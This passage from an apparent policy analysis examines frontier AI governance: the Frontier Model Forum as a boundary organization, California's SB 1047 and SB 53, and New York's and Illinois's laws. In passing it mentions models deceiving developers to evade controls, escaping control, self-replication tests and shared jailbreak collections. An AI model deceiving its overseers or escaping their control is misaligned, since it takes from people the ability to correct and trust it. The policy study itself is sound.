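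In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise whose chief executive had endorsed the Seoul commitments, published a model framework for developers. It sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that can trigger limits on development or release. The framework is structured much like a Western scaling policy and also focuses on biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. Chinese regulators already require security assessments before public release, but mainly to control content and address more ordinary security problems. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

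## The Frontier Model Forum as a go-between for industry and governments

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would set up or join a forum for agreeing on shared safety standards. Five days later four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, and the forum still had only those six members in June 2026.

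The Forum tells governments how its members handle severe risks, and it turns governments' requests into guidance for companies. Such a body could be a trusted intermediary or a mouthpiece for the industry, and science and technology studies has a fairly precise test for telling which it is.

### Boundary work and boundary organizations

The term "boundary work" comes from *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983), which describes how scientists persuade the public that they are the experts and their rivals are not. One example is John Tyndall, who lectured in Victorian London and wanted more money and standing for science. He had to distinguish science from religion because the clergy had great authority, and they credited the nation's prayers when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid. He also had to distinguish it from engineering because engineers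 had built the steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons doubted that science had helped. Gieryn concludes that science has no fixed boundary, because scientists draw it wherever it best supports their claim to authority or resources.

Because the boundary between science and politics can move, politicians may bend research to suit a policy, and experts may pass off a political choice as a technical one. David Guston, a scholar of science policy, proposed that some organisations keep the boundary stable by working on both sides of it. He called them boundary organizations and gave three criteria for them in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark et al., 2000).

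Such a body helps both sides make and use what Guston calls boundary objects, which each side needs for its own reasons. A patent, for example, lets a scientist show who made a discovery first and lets a politician measure what research money has produced. A "standardized package" also changes how both sides work, as a model agreement for joint research between government scientists and private firms can do. A boundary organization involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them. It is accountable to each side separately, so it succeeds only if it satisfies both. Guston considers such bodies a site of co-production.

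The Health Effects Institute, one of the report's case studies, is a useful comparison for frontier AI. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry distrusted each other's research on exhaust fumes. Congress then required carmakers to prove that their products did not threaten public health. An executive at an engine company and an agency official persuaded each side to put about $3 million into an independent institute. The funders approve appointments to its board, but the board then acts independently. One committee selects the research and another reviews the results, and the institute publishes the review with the findings. Independence alone didn't make the research useful, and in 1993 the National Academy of Sciences judged it to be of high quality but not relevant or timely enough.

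Guston had science and politics in mind as the two sides, and the concept doesn't transfer perfectly. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* questions how well the concept fits the way scientists and policymakers interact in international affairs. Frontier AI adds a further complication because many of the scientists work for the companies that governments want to regulate.

### What the Forum does

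The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three tasks: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it under an operating board of representatives from the member companies, which fund it through fees. It falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and other business leagues. The founding announcement, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, promised an advisory board to guide strategy, but the mission page mentions only the operating board.

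According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and show that it can develop or deploy them at scale. For membership purposes, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year. Companies slightly behind the leaders can therefore join, but people who study AI's effects without building large models can only advise the Forum. The membership rule is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, because it makes the ability to build the technology a condition of full standing in discussions of its safety.

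The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026, along with five formal comments to governments, all to US federal bodies. The AI Safety Fund, the Forum's grant programme, began its first round in April 2024 and announced further recipients in December 2025. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) written testimony to a House subcommittee, put the Forum's funding for security research and evaluations at more than $10 million. That amount is useful to outside researchers but small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

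In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged, among other things, collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The Forum's founding mandate was to share information with governments too, but a year into the agreement it reported exchanges only among its members. It planned to include other AI companies next and to build channels to governments "as needed".

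The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing information and reporting incidents are different tools. Companies share warnings voluntarily, while incident reports usually go one way, from industry to an authority, after something has gone wrong. The distinction is sensible, since companies might share less if every warning became a report to a regulator. But it also gives the Forum a reason to exclude officials from the voluntary sharing, where they would learn the most.

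### From an issue brief towards a national standard

The Forum's brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* shows how its work can reach governments. The brief came out on 8 November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. The Forum based it on the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice, and presented it as "a preliminary consensus among member firms". Footnotes match its parts to particular Seoul commitments, and one cites METR's comparison of company policies.

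According to the brief, a company should identify severe risks, set and explain thresholds, test its models against them, describe its safeguards, and explain who makes sure that it follows the framework. The companies and METR had already worked out most of this.

The brief narrowed some points. The Seoul promise to stop covered any deployment, but the brief's summary calls for a commitment to pause development or "deployment to the public", which does not cover use inside the company. The brief lists cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as risks, but found no broad consensus on whether to add others, such as models that act with increasing autonomy.

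The EU's drafters didn't accept that list, and their code, published eight months later, also requires companies to assess loss of control and harmful manipulation. The rest of the code has much in common with the brief, but both draw on the Seoul text and the companies' policies, so the similarity doesn't show that the Forum influenced the code.

California's SB 53 matches the Frontier Model Forum's wording more closely. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", along with national and international standards, into their frameworks. In April 2025, five months before the governor signed the law, the Forum had written that the twelve frameworks published by then showed "a growing industry consensus". This is weak evidence that legislators borrowed from the Forum, because such phrases are common in standards and the law's phrase names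 no organisation. The phrase's effect may matter more than its origin, since a company that has to explain how it follows an industry consensus can cite a document in which six of the largest developers set one out.

The Forum also sought recognition from federal standards bodies. In the *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it told NIST that frontier AI frameworks were a "novel risk management instrument" and that their tests differed significantly from those for other kinds of AI. This was also boundary work, because it marked off a specialty in which the Forum's members had the most experience.

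By mid-2026 a formal project was under way to turn such frameworks into a US standard. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the committee in charge, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to take part (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Its announcement quoted Meserole in support of the project and named him as moderator of a panel with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

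This is the best evidence that official bodies have taken up the Forum's subject, though perhaps not its exact text. If the project produces a national standard, California's developers will have to explain how they incorporate it. An open invitation could also make the standard broader than the brief, though companies can spare staff for long technical negotiations more easily than most civil society groups can.

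### How the Forum measures up

The Forum does well on Guston's first criterion. A safety framework is a good example of a boundary object, because a company can use it to plan tests and a legislature can require one by law. The Forum has helped both sides use frameworks, though it didn't invent them. The planned standard could become a standardized package if it changes both how companies test their models and how officials check the results.

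The Forum's record on participation is mixed. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* came from interviews and workshops with experts at member companies. For a later brief on biological tests, the Forum also consulted outside specialists in AI and biology. In February 2024 it became a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, which gave Forum staff regular opportunities to meet officials. The staff could serve as the mediators Guston describes, but they work for a board of company representatives, and outsiders take part when the Forum invites them.

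The Forum is weak on accountability, because its members fund it and sit on its board, while governments can only ignore its advice. The Forum acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that deciding how much risk is acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input". However, its published account of its governance mentions no vote on that question for the public or its representatives.

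The Forum also does not appear to hold its members to its own guidance. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the Forum's founders, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, departing from one of the brief's main elements. None of the titles the Forum published over the next five months concerns that decision.

The history of the Health Effects Institute suggests why it and the Frontier Model Forum turned out so differently. Carmakers had a legal duty to prove that their products were safe, and the regulator didn't trust industry research, so they had good reason to pay for evidence from an institute they didn't control. No US law imposed such a duty on AI developers in 2023, so they could set up a body that answered only to them and still be heard by policymakers in Washington.

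METR and the UK's AI Security Institute are the obvious rivals for the role. METR lists the Forum's brief beside its own comparison of company policies and offers to advise companies that are writing their own. Its documents are as useful as the Forum's, and it has no board of company representatives, but it has no formal duty to answer to a government. The AI Security Institute answers to ministers, and its tests have given both officials and companies evidence they can use. It depends on the companies for access, which they can refuse, but it isn't accountable to them. None of the three organizations meets all of Guston's criteria, though the institute comes closest because voters can at least remove the ministers in charge of it.

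### The case for calling it a trade association

The Forum could be described more simply as a trade association with unusually good technical staff. Its tax status, fees and board all fit that description. The main evidence against it is the Forum's policy against lobbying, which many trade associations would find unworkable. At the June 2026 hearing, Meserole said that he had not come to advocate particular policies, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

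In his written testimony, Meserole nevertheless asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might disclose information they had given it voluntarily. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels". He also warned that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the government dealt with "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission.

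The safety argument is real, because the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the members also have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models. The Forum published its brief on the subject on 23 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic published an article about distillation attacks. OpenAI had written to a House committee about the problem eleven days earlier. This shows how hard it is to separate technical advice from advocacy when the advice also serves the members' interests, though none of it is improper and it may not count as lobbying under the Forum's policy. Google, a member of the Forum, also had its own witness at the hearing, so two of the four people testifying represented the same group of companies.

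The Forum is therefore best understood as a trade association that does some of the work of a boundary organization. Its documents can still be accurate and useful, but legislators should treat its "consensus" as an agreement among regulated companies.

Governments sometimes bypass the Forum. In July 2026 a White House office reportedly sent a draft framework for reviewing new models straight to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). The Forum's policy against lobbying may explain why the companies responded directly rather than through the Forum.

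By September the same three companies were planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report in The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies based the plan on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, and they went ahead with a plan that included no government oversight.

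## How California wrote company safety frameworks into law

On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which allows civil penalties against large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. Exactly a year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, which built on the frameworks that companies already had. SB 1047 would have let the state challenge a framework that wasn't good enough, whereas SB 53 leaves nearly all of the content to the company.

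### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some costly modified versions. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut down every copy under its control, and write a "safety and security protocol". Much like a scaling policy, the protocol set out tests, safeguards and conditions for a shutdown, but it had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

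Besides following the protocol, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it would have needed an independent audit every year, and the state's Attorney General could have read the unredacted protocol and audit report.

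The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they counted more than 70 academics, 120 employees of frontier AI companies and several unions among its supporters. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. The safety community had seriously proposed licensing a year earlier, so the bill's supporters had already given up a good deal.

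Most developers still disliked the bill. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told him the bill would hinder innovation and investment. But Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, praised it.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that frontier models raise questions of national security, which belong to the federal government. Its letter cited the voluntary commitments to the White House as part of the federal effort already under way. The White House had presented those commitments as a bridge to government action, but OpenAI was using them to argue against a state law. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will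 slow innovation*, 2024). That was a little unfair, since the company did object to state agencies policing weapons risks.

In July 2024 Anthropic refused to support the bill as written and asked legislators to stop the state from enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred, except when a catastrophe was imminent (Anthropic, 2024). Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but they would choose what went in it. If a flaw in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and admitted that applying its own scaling policy to a first product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities".

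Legislators accepted many of these amendments and dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division, though they gave some of its powers to another agency. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain of this.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Yet he agreed that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. Wiener complained that Newsom's message criticised the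 bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not given this feedback while there was still time to change the bill.

### "Trust but verify"

Newsom assigned the analysis to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June. It took no position on any bill.

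Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should require them to publish what they know. The state also needs ways to check what they publish, such as independent evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and reports of things that go wrong. As a warning, the group cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it.

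In response to the governor's demand for evidence, the group also argued that policymakers in such a young field should use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, as well as harms that have already happened. If they relied only on past harms, the state couldn't act until damage had been done.

None of the report's authors or named reviewers listed an AI developer as an affiliation, which supports seeing these rules as independent expert advice. But the circle of experts was fairly small. One reviewer, Markus Anderljung, was the lead author of the 2023 white paper that had defined frontier AI, and another, Yoshua Bengio, had publicly backed SB 1047. The group took frontier models as its subject and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environment.

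Three weeks after the final report, Wiener rewrote SB 53, which until then had covered whistleblowers and public computing. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, cited the experts and the Seoul commitments, and said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public.

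### What SB 53 requires

The law defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that met both tests when the law passed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

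Most duties in SB 53 depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade its developer's or user's control; or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack on a power grid may well fall outside this definition if a gang directs the model step by step. SB 1047 had covered a model that gave a person precise instructions for a cyberattack.

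A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from models it uses only in-house. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

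Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model.

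Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and they are confidential.

**Incidents.** A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already occurred. For example, a developer has to report the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

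The new whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. The text in AGORA also preserves an older California law under which other employees can report violations. For these reasons, a later San Francisco Public Press investigation seems too pessimistic in concluding that the law does not protect people who speak up before harm occurs.

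Only California's Attorney General can sue under the law, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company right at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's 3% ceiling would be $15 million for the same company. The California penalty covers missing reports, false statements and failures to follow a framework, and the law doesn't change liability for deaths under other laws. The Public Press's figure of $20,000 per life, which divides $1 million by 50 victims, is therefore misleading.

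### The law beside Anthropic's policy

Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 and wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The company's scaling policy supports this claim for the framework, but less so for the reports to the state.

| Subject | Anthropic's practice before the law | What SB 53 does |
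|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | In its policy since 2023 | Requires large developers to describe theirs, at whatever level they choose |
| Safeguards and security of weights | In its policy since 2023 | Makes the developer's own measures binding |
| Test results at release | Published in system cards | Requires summaries |
| Changes to the framework | Published before they took effect, under the 2023 policy | Allows 30 days, but requires reasons |
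| Risks from internal use | No duty to report to California | Adds regular confidential summaries |
| Critical incidents | No duty to report to California | Adds deadlines for reporting |
| False statements about the framework | No specific penalty | Adds a penalty, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Pausing when safeguards are not ready | Promised | Requires nothing |

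The law's additions mostly concern what information the state receives. The law sets no minimum standard for safety. For example, a developer must describe its approach to "using third parties", but it could arguably comply by writing that it rarely uses any.

### Complying with a document one writes oneself

If a company's framework promises a particular test of biological knowledge before every release and the company skips the test, the Attorney General can sue. If the framework promises only to test "as appropriate", a violation will be very hard to prove. Companies write their own frameworks, so they have a legal incentive to choose the vaguer wording.

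SB 1047 had addressed this problem directly, by requiring protocols that an outsider could check and a duty of reasonable care that applied regardless of what the company had promised. SB 53 has neither, so it gives the most careful companies a reason to promise less, even though Stelling and colleagues found that many of the frameworks' commitments were already vague.

A company can also change its promises. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to keep its commitment to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026. The law only requires a company to publish the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days. During that time, the published framework could differ from the one the company follows.

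Still, it matters that compliance is compulsory. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. Under SB 53 the same breach is illegal, so employees have a definite violation to report and the Attorney General has one to investigate. A company may still weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly and give reasons.

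### What the companies bargained away

Legislators had narrowed Wiener's tougher July version "to address opposition concerns", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by the time the committee held its last hearing on 11 September 2025. The table draws on the committee's list and, for weight theft and the number of victims, on the San Francisco Public Press.

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law |
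|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
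| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Victims needed for a catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 |

Legislators narrowed other definitions too. They folded a separate category of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk, and excluded information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. Only the change in the last row of the table clearly made the law stricter. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener why the threshold should be a hundred victims.

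It's hard to say who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesman said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part. Anthropic gave "technical assistance", and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the Public Press asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer.

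In a letter of July 2024, Anthropic asked for frameworks whose content was up to each company, no new regulator, 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, no whistleblower rules for contractors, and an exemption for lawful government operations. SB 53 has all of these, though the exemption covers only the federal government. This doesn't prove that the letter was the reason, since other companies wanted some of the same provisions. But legislators left out what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, which was liability for a catastrophe that a poor protocol had helped to cause. That liability was meant to discipline companies that wrote their own rules.

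The sponsors this time, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, had to decide how much to concede to the companies. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that his side took seriously the developers' fears about trade secrets and about employees abusing whistleblower protection. Some other early supporters were unhappy with the result. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it was "nowhere near good enough". Whether the concessions amount to regulatory capture depends partly on what the public could have got without them, and a second veto was a real possibility.

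Among the developers, only Anthropic publicly backed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. It got a small part of what it asked for, in that the state may accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political fund to resist AI regulation. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

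These trade groups quoted the governor's experts against the bill. The experts, Bommasani and colleagues, had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a dangerous model, but SB 53 now had a revenue test. The groups were right that the test contradicted this advice. The final law also dropped the audits and the coverage of contractors, both of which fitted the experts' advice much better than the revenue test did. These cuts removed much of the verification from the "trust but verify" approach.

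When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he faulted it for covering only the largest models. Yet the bill he later signed kept the same computing threshold, and its revenue test limited the main duties to even fewer companies. He probably cared more about how demanding the duties were than about which models they covered.

### An enforceable floor or codified self-regulation

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day. Supporters value it as a minimum standard. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that SB 53 would hold them all to the same standard. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* finds that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, but argues that it makes public accountability a lasting institution. Thomas Woodside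 of the Secure AI Project defended transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators write later laws against harms nobody can yet predict.

Critics see SB 53 as self-regulation under the state's name, a view summed up in KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Industry groups also objected, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes how their complaints had changed since 2024. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned that liability would ruin small companies, but against SB 53 they raised concerns about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, which suggests that much less was at stake for them.

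The critics describe the law's safety content more accurately. The law sets minimum requirements for publication and honesty, but none for how safe a model must be. Anthropic itself warned in August 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 adds a fine for companies that break their plans, but it doesn't penalize them for having weak plans.

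Woodside's argument is stronger, because a legislature that lacks information may reasonably start by collecting some. But the argument depends on who can see that information. Companies can redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General a general right to read what they removed, but SB 53 does not. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. Legislators may therefore learn from the report that a model escaped its developer's control without learning which company developed it.

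## New York, Illinois and the first year of compliance

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but by March 2026 New York had amended it to follow SB 53 closely. Illinois enacted a third law in July 2026 and included the independent audits that California's legislators had cut.

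### How the RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

The June version of the RAISE Act applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, these developers had two main duties. They had to write and publish a safety protocol for their most powerful models, and they had to put "appropriate" safeguards in place against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. The state's Attorney General could sue a company that failed in either duty. A company could therefore have fully followed its own protocol and still lost in court, much as it could have under SB 1047.

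Technology companies lobbied against New York's RAISE Act. Meta opposed it through three groups, Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to scale the bill back. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul agreed to sign the original bill in December, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the next year.

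Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The complaint is fair about a word like "appropriate", but the California text on which New York based its law is no more specific about how safe a model must be, because it leaves each company to fill in the details.

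Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless people are in imminent danger. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law and share enforcement with the Attorney General. The office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

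The office can also write rules, which may turn out to be its most important power. It may be able to make parts of New York's law stricter without another vote by the legislature, whereas in California only the legislature can change which companies SB 53 covers. But the office might rarely use this power.

### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 27 May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and he did so on 6 July.

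The Illinois law follows California's and New York's in most respects. Its main addition is an annual compliance audit. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must retain an independent third party to conduct it, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

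| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments on 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Framework written by the company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Enforced by | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Attorney General |

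A compliance auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but need not decide whether they were the right tests. The developer also hires the auditor, and few people outside the companies have experience testing frontier models. The audits' usefulness will depend heavily on how strictly Illinois interprets "independent".

Even so, the audit requirement had broader support than the unanimous vote suggests. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required yearly audits. On 2 June 2026, six days after the Illinois House vote, it proposed that Congress write the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). OpenAI could apparently accept an audit requirement, at least in exchange for an end to separate state rules.

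Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimated California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market. Developers offer the same models across the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. Dunne (2026) thinks the states deliberately coordinated, with California requiring disclosure, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding an audit requirement.

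John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws. Bailey considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute generally favours free markets, so its support shows that these laws now cause little division among people who disagree about regulation, and may also show that the laws demand little.

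### One framework for the law and another for the company

On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said the framework would serve as its compliance document for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its responsible scaling policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy".

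OpenAI did something similar on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework in California and as the public summary that the EU's code of practice calls for. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its older Preparedness Framework remains in use and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

A company that has both a voluntary safety policy and the framework required by SB 53 can promise less in the framework, which the state enforces. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months after that, it dropped its promise to pause. The promise was in its scaling policy, which it had already designated as voluntary, so SB 53's rules on revising a framework arguably didn't apply to the change.

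There are innocent reasons for the split. Lawyers want a stable text that matches the statute, while researchers want to revise their methods as they learn. But the most ambitious promises are now likely to be in the documents that are hardest to enforce.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Anthropic's compliance framework repeats SB 53's language on revisions almost word for word, which is some of the clearest evidence that the laws influenced the companies in turn. The influence on paperwork is much easier to show than any influence on testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it says the frameworks have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

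#### Changes that readers would miss

Zhu collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, Zhu checked whether the developer had disclosed it in its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

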